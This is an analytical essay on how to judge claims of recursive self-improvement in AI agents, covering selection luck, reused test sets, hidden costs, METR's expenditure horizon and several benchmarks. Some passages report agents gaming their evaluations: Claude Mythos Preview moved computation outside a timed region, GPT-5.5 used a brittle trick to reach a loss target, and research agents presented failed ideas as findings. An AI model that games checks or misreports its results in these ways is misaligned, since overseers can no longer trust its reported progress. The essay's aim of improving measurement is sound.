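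The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it scores each new agent with executable tests. Its developers use performance on software engineering as a proxy for an agent's ability to improve its own code. In the control run, they freeze the component that modifies the agents. Hyperagents also allows the routine that proposes rewrites to be rewritten. Each system has a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that makes the changes, and the control freezes the meta agent. Both projects also tested versions without the archive to find out how much of the progress came from keeping old agents.

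This kind of comparison measures the total value of letting the improver change, which is arguably what a developer most wants to know. But it doesn't isolate the difference between an earlier improver and a later one, because the two runs are soon working on different systems. If the run with the changing improver gains more in round ten, its improver may be better, or its system may have reached a point where improvements are easier to find.

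In a small experiment by Lu on programs that choose questions for a teacher, the benefit of self-revision depended on whether the type of task shifted and which method it was compared with. In the 12-dimensional version of the task, every program asked exactly 12 questions. The frozen and self-revising programs performed identically before the shift. Afterwards, the frozen program had settled an average of 9.4% of inputs before it finished learning, compared with 49.7% for the self-revising one. A simple greedy rule, which picked questions using only the current sample, then did better than the self-revising program while using less computation.

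A good coding agent isn't necessarily good at improving agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a swap test, which would have an early agent and a late agent both rewrite the same third agent. Chen and colleagues point to work on a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent's own benchmark score could diverge from the performance of its descendants.

Hyperagents comes closer to a swap test with an experiment that transfers evolved agents to new tasks. Chen and colleagues don't count it as one because the task agent is transferred along with the meta agent, so good results could be due to the task agent.

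The two projects also differ in how well they measure the product. According to Chen and colleagues, the main scores for the Darwin Gödel Machine include tasks that also guided the search, and its paper doesn't report two or more full reruns with independent evaluation. Hyperagents avoids both problems.

### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues measured how often researchers provide the evidence their claims need. They searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. Of these, 114 described and tested an improvement loop, and 90 called their own system recursively self-improving. They read the full texts for five kinds of claim, and the counts below are for those 90 studies.

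| Claim | Main evidence required | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tests on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 |
| Gains accumulate | Independent scores for successive versions | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more full reruns with independent scores | 20 of 90 |
| The improver is better | A swap test at a matched budget | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |
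| Improver gains compound | Repeated swap tests with a growing difference | Not counted |

The counts include any study that reports the right kind of test, whether or not the result was favourable. They are also fairly lenient. For example, six of the 27 studies with scores for successive versions used tasks that weren't fully separate from development.

Most researchers who claim a better improver do offer some comparison. Of the 26 studies, 23 report one, and in 22 of those the proposed method wins. But most of the comparisons answer a different question. Seven compare a changing improver with a frozen one over a full run. Another nine do something else, such as freezing a different part of the system or comparing it with an unrelated method. Three start both improvers from the same place without stating that the budgets match. That leaves four swap tests that meet the full standard:

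- *MetaRSI* has the clearest positive result. Its developers made two copies of one system and improved each on the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one 7.2.
- *STOP* applies a code-improving program to its own source code. The revised improver helped when it ran on GPT-4, but not on the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.
- *Sivia* compares an initial and a learned procedure for updating the same skill, and the learned one did better.
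- *MASS* compares two generations of a model as designers of workflows, and the later one did better. However, the same model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. AI judges reported gains for the overall system, but its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat or fell slightly.

These results make it plausible that an AI system can improve an improver at least once under the right conditions, but they are weak evidence for anything more. Luo and colleagues argue that true recursion also requires the improved improver to help produce its own next improvement, which takes at least two rounds to test. In their review of physical AI, they found no study that had isolated a gain due to recursion.

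AIDE² isn't among the 26 studies because Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to have a better improver. Chen and colleagues do credit the AIDE² ignition test as a proper swap test with an uncertain result. It is more relevant than the tests run by most of the teams that claim a better improver.

Cost explains part of the gap. Of the 90 studies, 73% report only one run of the loop or don't give the number of runs, and each run can involve training models or thousands of agent attempts. But design choices also help explain why swap tests are missing. A team that paid for a frozen-improver run could often have used some of the money to start two improvers from the same system.

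### How reliable the audit is

An AI assistant did the first round of coding for the audit, and it made a lot of mistakes. A human coder independently checked a random sample of 30 studies. Where the two disagreed, a third reader who didn't know which answer was whose sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases.

In the corrected sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems were tested on tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% in the full audit, and 14% had independently scored reruns, compared with 22%. The sample contains only 22 such studies, so these figures are imprecise, but the full audit probably overstates how often researchers test their systems properly.

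The coding behind the finding on improvers was better checked. A separate coder, who didn't see the earlier codes, read all 43 works that either claimed a better improver or seemed to contain a relevant comparison. The two sets of codes agreed on the type of comparison 81% of the time. The main uncertainty comes from the small number of studies. Four out of 26 studies is 15%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 34%.

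Searching for a phrase also misses similar work that uses other names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same criteria to 20 established works that Hao Wu and colleagues had selected for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey. Eight of these claim a better improver and seven include a comparison at a matched budget, but only STOP has a swap test.

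The survey by Wu and colleagues also describes how eight of those works tested their systems. Chen and colleagues converted these descriptions into their own ratings of whether the test tasks were separate, whether the improver was tested, and whether budgets matched. The two teams agreed on 20 of the 24 ratings, including all those for the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents.

Chen and colleagues were stricter about the use of test tasks in two cases. They marked down ADAS, which searches for better agent designs, because its developers used test accuracy to choose which agents to try on other tasks. They also marked down Meta-Rewarding, in which a model learns from its own judgements, because its developers compared settings on the same benchmark they used for their reported results.

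Chen and colleagues give more generous ratings in the other two cases, which concern tests of the improver. Wu and colleagues list no such test for Meta-Rewarding, but Chen and colleagues give it partial credit for its comparison with an earlier method. Promptbreeder evolves the instructions it uses to rewrite prompts. Chen and colleagues give it full credit for a run with those instructions frozen, although the survey's description implies only partial credit. Neither the comparison nor the frozen run is a swap test, so STOP remains the only established work with one, whichever ratings are right.

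## What can make the curve rise when nothing has improved?

Each rewrite that AIDE² accepted set a new record grade, and a long enough series of noisy grades will contain new records even if nothing is improving.

### Lucky scores

Imagine 100 versions of an agent that are all equally good, so that their scores differ only by luck. The second version has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of new records after the first version is:

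1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

A loop that keeps each version that beats the previous best score would count about four improvements. If the random variation in scores follows a normal distribution, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. On a test of 100 questions where every version has a 60% chance of getting each question right, the best score would be about 72%.

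AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run and two and four in the repeats, for a total of 13. If each run had 100 versions, luck alone would produce an average of 12.6 acceptances across the three runs. It would produce seven or more in a single run about one time in nine.

The comparison is rough, so it doesn't show that AIDE² found nothing. It assumes that the repeats were as long as the main run, which seems likely since Srikanth and colleagues say the repeats followed the same protocol. It also ignores the rewrites that were too buggy to grade, though these hardly matter, because with 80 graded versions the expected number of records would be 4.0. The bigger problem is that it treats all rewrites as equally good, when many make a working agent worse. A bad rewrite seldom sets a record by luck, so the number of lucky acceptances could be well below four.

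Luck also produces an apparent slowdown, because records get harder to beat. If the versions were equally good, half of 100-version runs would have no new record in their last 50 versions. The slowdown in AIDE²'s main run was already weak evidence that the search was becoming less effective, because there were few rewrites, and this effect makes it weaker still.

The size of the rise is a bit more informative than the number of steps. For luck to explain all of the 0.075 rise in the incumbent's grade, the chance error in a grade would need a standard deviation of about 0.03, assuming AIDE₀'s own grade was neither lucky nor unlucky. Srikanth and colleagues call gaps of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so the true standard deviation is probably larger than those gaps, but it's hard to say by how much.

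The fresh benchmarks are much better evidence, because luck in the selection doesn't carry over to them. On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ by 254 points, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. The strength of that evidence doesn't depend on how many rewrites the loop accepted.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much luck inflates scores in small loops. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set that stayed the same in every round. The researchers also tested accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

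They model the expected overstatement for the best candidate in a round as:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences in quality. κ is how many standard deviations above average the best of several random draws tends to be. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

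Suppose the true quality of four rewrites varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then σ, the standard deviation of the measured scores, is about 3.2, and h², the share of their variance that comes from true quality, is 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring rewrite will score 3.3 points above the mean of the four, but only 0.3 points of that will be real.

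The real loops were sometimes nearly as bad. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's apparent advantage over the other candidates was real. In Hu and Tang's preregistered study, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

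Harmful changes can also pass the comparison. If a rewrite lowers true performance by 2 points and the comparison has a chance error of 2 points, the rewrite will beat the incumbent about 16% of the time. When it does, it will appear to be a gain of about 1 point on average.

An incumbent that scored well by luck also sets too high a bar for later candidates. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in", although their experiments don't isolate how much real progress it prevents. Luck could therefore raise the curve early on and then flatten it, without either change reflecting much about the system's ability.

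None of the stricter rules for accepting changes that Hu and Tang tried did better over whole runs than keeping any change that raised the score. A more dependable remedy is to leave the loop alone and correct the improvement it reports, by testing the starting version and the current one on 64 questions never used for selection. This removes the average bias, though a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 2 points would take about 580 questions.

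### Using the same test repeatedly

Those extra questions stay fresh only as long as their results don't influence the search. If researchers or an improver use the scores to decide what to try next, later versions start to fit the quirks of that test. This is adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody sees any of the questions.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so nobody can really do better than 50%. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers and receives only the total score for each. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below half, then answer each question by majority vote among the 1,000 sets. The vote will score about 60%, because each total score contains a little information about the answer key and the vote combines it.

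*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem for machine-learning competitions. If competitors choose all their submissions in advance, the largest error in the scores grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then multiply the worst-case error by 10, compared with about 1.4 when submissions are chosen in advance.

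Their remedy, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the competitor's best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the competitor receives it in rounded form. Otherwise, they receive the old best score again. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the competitor makes, so it reveals very little about the answer key.

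For k submissions and n test questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, halving this bound takes about eight times as many questions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of questions needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. The same concern would apply to a laboratory that ran ten searches against one benchmark and pooled the results.

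Overfitting in practice is often milder than the worst case. Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition where little overfitting had occurred, and its leaderboard wasn't significantly different from Kaggle's. But an automated improver can make far more submissions than most people would, so self-improvement loops may overfit more.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method for these loops, called REUSE. REUSE reports to the improver only whether a candidate became the new incumbent, and if so, which one. The improver never receives a score from the evaluation set.

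Even these decisions leak some information, because the improver can use them when it writes the next candidates. But only a limited number of sequences of decisions are possible, and REUSE requires enough evidence to allow for all of them. In round t, after p promotions, each of K candidates gets an error allowance of:

δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

α is the acceptable chance of any false promotion in the whole run, which was 5% in the experiments. The weights w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) divide that chance among the rounds and the possible numbers of earlier promotions. C(t − 1, p) counts the ways the earlier promotions could be spread over the earlier rounds, and the power of K accounts for which candidate won each time and which is now being tested.

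REUSE then uses half the allowance to test whether luck could plausibly explain how many tasks the candidate won, among those where it and the incumbent got different results. It promotes the candidate only if luck could not. It uses the other half of the allowance to calculate a minimum size for the improvement.

The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the kind of task the evaluation set represents. It holds only if the evaluation set is independent of everything that shaped the search at the start and influences the search only through the promotion decisions. A public benchmark whose answers were in a language model's training data would break the first condition.

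The evidence required grows much more slowly than the allowance shrinks. With eight candidates per round, the allowance falls from 0.0016 in round 1 to about 3 in a trillion in round 50 if two candidates have been promoted by then. If the candidate and incumbent get different results on 10% of 2,000 tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises over those rounds from about 2.7 points to 5.2.

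A loop can avoid much of that increase by screening candidates on other data and rarely using the evaluation set. If it tests only one candidate at a time on that set, the threshold is about 3.2 points on the fourth test after two promotions. Sun and colleagues used such screening, and in a follow-up with ten runs, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run.

In the researchers' main experiment, a small Qwen model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that predicts forest cover from features such as elevation and soil type. They ran each method 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and checked every promotion on another 50,000 examples that no method could access. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on those 50,000 examples.

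| Promotion rule | Promotions per run (2,000 examples) | False promotions in 30 runs (2,000 examples) | Real improvement in points (2,000 examples) | Real improvement in points (10,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it beats the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| The same rule, building on any of the top four versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Ordinary 5% significance test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
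| Significance test with the 5% split evenly over all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, simple keep-if-better made four times as many promotions as REUSE and reached the same final score. Nearly one in five of its promotions were false, so counting promotions would greatly exaggerate the progress. But the false promotions did little damage. The worst lowered the score by 0.89 points, and the evaluation set overstated the total improvement by an average of only 0.43 points. Overfitting is a far smaller problem for the final score with thousands of examples than with the 16 questions in Hu and Tang's smallest loops.

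It's also unclear how much of REUSE's success is due to its promotion rule and how much to the screening. In a variant that tested one candidate on the evaluation set every round, REUSE still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it made only 1.0 promotions per run instead of 3.2. Much of its success therefore seems to come from using the evaluation set sparingly.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for research agents. A forest-cover prediction costs almost nothing, but AIDE²'s agents could spend up to $5 on a single ALE-Bench task. Testing one version on 2,000 such tasks could cost $10,000, and testing 99 rewrites nearly $1 million. Until such tasks get much cheaper, teams that build research agents will probably have to accept weaker guarantees or look only for large improvements.

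### Costs outside the budget

The curve can also rise without any improvement if the budget leaves out some of the work. A search that tries a task five times while revising a harness has had five chances to solve it. To tell whether the revisions helped, researchers need to compare the result with five attempts using the original harness.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using three language models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the agents had no tests to check their work, a single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average. Making five attempts and letting the model pick the best raised this to 72.3%. Five rounds of automatic harness revision gave 67.4%, slightly less than the single attempt.

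With tests available, the original harness solved 67.6% of tasks in a single attempt, and the revised harness solved 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed, the search that revised the harness reached 79.0%, but five attempts with the original harness reached 82.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from making several attempts.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages harness revision. Repeated attempts use the same compute again on every new task, whereas a team could build a good harness once and use it thousands of times. The search was also short, with five rounds compared with 99 rewrites in AIDE². But a reusable harness is valuable only if it works on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that the revised harnesses generalised poorly to held-out tasks. On long games, however, they found that revising the harness for each game beat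 repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench, at matched budgets.

Failed work should count toward the improvement budget too. AIDE²'s buggy rewrites got no grade, but they still used compute. The main run's eight days also exclude the two repeats. A team that wanted its own AIDE₈₅ couldn't know in advance whether it would get a seven-rewrite run or a two-rewrite run, so a good result takes more compute on average than the best run used.

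Human work is even easier to overlook. Luo and colleagues point out that each new version of a robot's software can require robot time and human supervision and add wear to the robot, and a person may have to put the objects back after a failed attempt. Benchmarks also need human work. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had outdated software or instructions that didn't match their tests. If an agent scores higher after such repairs, researchers have to retest its older versions on the repaired tasks before they can call the difference an improvement.

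A stronger model in the outer loop can also raise the curve by adding knowledge it already had. Some of the gain in AIDE² may come from Claude Opus 4.7 rewriting the harness to put its existing knowledge into a form that the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash could use. This is useful, but the gains might stop once the harness contains everything relevant that Opus knows. Running Gemini in both loops would help show how much Opus contributed.

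Falling prices can raise a curve even if nobody changes the agent. Suppose an agent scores 5 points higher each time it can use twice as many tokens, and the price of tokens halves every year. If the agent is tested each year at $5 per task, its score will rise 5 points a year. Researchers can correct for this by retesting the oldest version at current prices. An eight-day run is too short for this to matter much, but price cuts could cause most of the rise in a curve covering several years.

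The choice of unit can determine which of two agents looks better. Suppose two agents make equally good attempts, so the one that makes more attempts scores higher. Agent A uses a large model and gives short answers. Each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and 2 minutes, costs 10 cents, and uses 2 quadrillion computing operations. Agent B uses a small model and gives long answers. Each attempt takes 40,000 tokens and 4 minutes, costs 4 cents, and uses 0.8 quadrillion operations.

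| Budget per task | Attempts by A | Attempts by B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20 | 50 | B |
| 400,000 tokens | 40 | 10 | A |
| 1 hour | 30 | 15 | A |
| 40 quadrillion operations | 20 | 50 | B |

If B could make ten attempts at once, it would make 150 in an hour and win on time as well. A customer would probably care most about dollars or hours. Operations are a better unit for comparisons over several years because they don't depend on prices, but companies that sell access to models rarely publish the figures needed to count them.

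The unit mattered for AIDE₈₅ too, since its short prompts could buy extra steps under a dollar limit but not under FML-Bench's step limit.

Equal limits don't guarantee equal spending either. When Srikanth and colleagues raised the ALE-Bench limit to $20, 48 of AIDE₀'s attempts ended early because their prompts had grown too long for the model. Crashing is a weakness in an agent, so a lower score is reasonable. But some of AIDE₈₅'s lead at $20 comes from AIDE₀ being unable to spend its full budget, rather than from spending the same amount less effectively.

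### Problems with the score

Measuring success as a percentage can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose each new version of an agent doubles the odds of solving a typical task, starting from odds of 1 to 16. The success rates of successive versions are 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gains grow from 5 percentage points to 17, then shrink back to 5. Someone who saw only the first five versions might conclude that progress was accelerating, or that it was slowing if they saw only the last five, even though each version doubled the odds.

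A ceiling can also hide a real difference between methods. On Terminal-Bench, repeated refinement with GPT-5.4 solved 93.3% of tasks within five attempts, so a better harness could add little. Wang and colleagues suggest that harness revision did better on games partly because the games were hard enough to leave room for improvement.

Harder tasks are the best remedy, but they make it difficult to compare new versions with old ones that score close to zero on them. Researchers can also report the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's budget would have to grow for it to match the new score. This avoids treating a one-point gain near the ceiling as equal to one in the middle of the scale, but it doesn't help if no budget would get the old method to the new score.

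Averaging over unlike tasks can also make a large gain on one task look like a broad improvement. Relative to AIDE₀, AIDE₈₅'s scores were 17% higher on ALE-Bench, 6% higher on MLE-Bench, 33% higher on FML-Bench and 203% higher on WeatherBench 2. The average is about 65%, but more than three quarters of it comes from the single task in WeatherBench 2, where AIDE₀'s score was very uncertain. Srikanth and colleagues sensibly report the four benchmarks separately.

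The private grade has the same weakness. If a grade averages ten tasks, raising the score on one of them from 0 to 0.75 adds 0.075, as much as the incumbent gained in the whole main run. Repairing one broken task could do this, so researchers who publish an averaged curve should also publish the score for each task.

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer. Fresh tasks don't protect against this if the same scorer marks them. REUSE wouldn't detect it either, because it defines a real improvement as a higher expected score. A rewrite that exploited those flaws on every task would therefore count as a large improvement.

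Detecting a false gain requires a separate measure that the loop doesn't optimise, such as the test of AIDE²'s kernels in real training code. A separate measure matters even more for robots, because a sensor that wrongly reports a secure grasp can reward a faulty movement, which the robot then learns to repeat. The sensor would report the same false success with every new object until someone checked whether the robot was actually holding it.

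## How much progress does extra spending buy?

Even an accurate score at a fixed budget is only one point on the curve of score against spending. An agent that scores 60 with $10 per task might score 90 with $1,000, or only 61. A buyer can learn nearly everything from one point if scores level off at a low budget, but if they keep rising, evaluators also need to know how much each further dollar adds.

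### Where the agent and human curves cross

In July 2026, METR proposed summarising such a curve by its "expenditure horizon", the dollar value at which an agent and a human with the same budget achieve the same improvement. In a note on measures of ability published the same week, METR (2026) defines it as:

h = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here x is the amount spent, and s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the agent's and the human's scores after spending it. The horizon h is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the human.

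Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 of work. Suppose also that an agent makes it 0.3% faster with its first $100, and that each tenfold increase in spending adds another 0.5 percentage points.

| Budget | Human speed-up | Agent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 1.3% |

The agent is far ahead at $100 and far behind at $10,000, and its horizon is $2,500.

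A developer shouldn't spend the whole $2,500 on the agent, though, because after about $540, each further dollar would buy more progress if spent on human work. By then the agent has found a 0.67% speed-up that would have cost about $1,670 in human work, so switching saves about $1,130. METR considers this saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but finds it harder to estimate.

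METR uses an "apple-picking" model to explain why an agent that is good value at $100 would be worse value if run a hundred times. In this model, agents can reach only the lower branches, so a second run finds fewer apples because the first has already picked the easy ones. An agent should therefore have a shorter horizon on code that other agents have already worked on.

An earlier version of this comparison used RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven machine-learning engineering problems. Agents did better than human experts at low budgets and worse at high ones.

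The measure works only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the human's. If the agent outscores the human at every budget, the curves never cross, and METR suggests comparing what each would spend to reach the same score. If the curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

### The NanoGPT runs

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest resembles real work on training methods. Progress over the past year has also come in many small steps, which makes a human curve easier to estimate.

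To get that curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and discussions. The model's total for the six records was 37% too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. That gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

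This figure is rough. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the cost of a 1% improvement between about $1,600 and $3,900. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas for 18 records, or 28 hours per record. METR doesn't count this time, though it exceeds the average of 24 hours that the two contributors gave for the six records. The true human cost is therefore probably higher than $2,500, which would make the agents look better by comparison.

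METR gave six models one long run each, starting from a record set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for model calls and chips over five days. Lucky timings had inflated the scores the agents saw, so METR afterwards reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

On retesting, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. METR also calculated horizons for the two newest models under different assumptions about the human cost:

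| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work is cheaper than METR thinks, Opus 4.8's horizon could shrink more than 25-fold, and GPT-5.5 would move slightly ahead. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 limit METR gives for a run, so it presumably assumes that the curve stays flat beyond the data. METR argues that the ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar values. That is reasonable when one model is at zero and another is in the thousands, but the ranking of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

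METR's error bands reflect noise in timing the solutions, not how much a second run by the same model might differ. Each curve also comes from a single long run. An agent with a $10,000 budget may explore widely at first, and so look worse at $1,000 than it would with a $1,000 budget.

The agents probably spent more than necessary. They had 32 chips available throughout, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. But METR doesn't expect a cheaper harness to change the horizons much, because the curves flatten early. In the example above, halving the agent's costs would raise its horizon only from $2,500 to about $2,960.

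A bigger problem is that not all of the speed-ups are useful. Opus 4.8's final code was about 1.5% faster than the starting record and GPT-5.5's about 1%, but the contest's maintainer would accept changes worth only 60% of the first gain and 50% of the second. He would reject, for example, GPT-5.5's trick of freezing part of the model when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target, which helps reach this particular target but is too brittle to be much use elsewhere. The published horizons include the gains from such tricks.

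METR estimates the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000. A horizon of $3,300 is small by comparison, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest. The horizon doesn't measure how much agents speed up the people who use them, which could matter more.

Extra spending is less of a concern for METR's older measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For each model, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared agent and human costs on tasks near that length, counting only those where the agent succeeded. The agents cost much less than people, and the ratio of agent cost to human cost didn't rise from model to model.

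### The Vals RSI Index

METR followed a few models across many budgets. The *Vals RSI Index* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, instead compares 27 models at one budget per task. Each model gets four research problems and works alone until its time runs out.

| Task | Limits | How Vals AI tests the result | Baseline | Reference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
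| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 24 hours, one H100 | Exact reconstruction of the file | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.2435 | 1.2505 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Improve a small language model's training program | 24 hours, one H100 | Three retrainings, scored on hidden text | 1.3699 bits per byte | 0.85 | 0.8232 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Improve the harness of an AI judge | 12 hours, no GPUs | 24 hidden apps | 50% agreement | 93.6% | 81.46% (GPT-6 Sol) |
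| Train an existing model for financial questions | 30 hours, 16 GPUs, $100 of outside model calls | 126 hidden questions | 35.38% correct | 59.42% | 44.53% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Bits per byte measures how much space the text takes up or how badly a model predicts it, so lower is better. The compression task has no hidden data, but the compressor's own size counts toward the score, so an agent can't improve its score just by storing the text in the compressor.

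Vals AI converts each result to a logarithmic scale, where 0 is the baseline, 0.5 the reference and 1 a theoretical best. The index is the average of the four scores. In the update of 15 October 2026, it is about 0.38 for Claude Fable 5.2, 0.37 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.36 for Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI ran each task only once per model, so a rerun could easily change the order of these three.

On the finance task, extra spending often made results worse. Twenty of the 27 models scored zero, and 18 of those submitted something worse than the model they started with. The index doesn't go below zero, so these submissions scored the same as returning the original model unchanged. The two most expensive runs cost $2,901 (Claude Opus 4.7) and $2,411 (GPT-5.5), and they cut accuracy from 35.4% to 17.4% and 1.5%, respectively. Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, rejected both, and reached 40.0% by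 giving the original model better instructions.

More experiments didn't reliably help either. On the language-model task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 trials and reached 0.9475, while Fable 5.1 ran 47 and reached 0.8536.

The index fixes the time and the hardware, but not the cost of running the research agent. Four runs cost $3,038 with GPT-6 Astra and $393 with GPT-6.1 Sol, yet both models average about 0.27. If Vals AI had fixed spending instead, the ranking could be quite different.

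The human reference result for the language-model task comes from a 2019 paper, whose model was trained for 175 hours on an older chip. The best agents' programs beat that result with 30 minutes of training on one H100. This is a large gain in efficiency, but the agents could draw on years of later research. Vals AI found that the strongest entries mostly combined and tuned known techniques.

The index measures how well a model makes improvements in a single round, on problems that people chose. The agents improve a compressor, a small model, another model's harness and a model from another company. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but none of these tasks is recursive, because nobody uses the results to make the next round of improvements. Rising scores would mean that newer models are better at making improvements, but human researchers with larger budgets could be the cause. Vals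 AI's own description of the index, a measure of "progress toward this capability", is more accurate than the name.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic also lists 16.5x for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34x for Claude Opus 4.6 in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on its testing.

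Anthropic calls the comparison like-for-like, but it publishes the scores without the number of tokens, hours or dollars each model could use. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether every model had the same budget, or how much of the rise came from longer or more expensive runs.

Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million, so it retested Opus 4.6. The harness can also make a large difference. On another task in the same set, speeding up a GPU kernel, Opus 4.6 reached 190x with the standard harness and 427x with an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399x, so the experimental harness improved Opus 4.6's result slightly more than switching to the newer model would have.

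Mythos Preview also cheated on the training-code task by moving the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic excluded the invalid attempts it found and had people check the top scores.

As Anthropic warns, the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. On NanoGPT, where people had been removing inefficiencies for nearly two years, Opus 4.8 found a speed-up of only about 1.5%. The two tests used different models and rules, but most of the gap between 1.5% and 52x probably comes from the starting code. The rise from 3x to 52x is still strong evidence that Anthropic's newer models, with whatever budgets they had, are much better at this kind of optimisation.

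### Research without a numerical target

The agents in all these tests were trying to improve a number that a program could calculate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no such number. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

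One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have shifted from what it was built for. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and separate credit for GPUs.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering without serious trouble, fixing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

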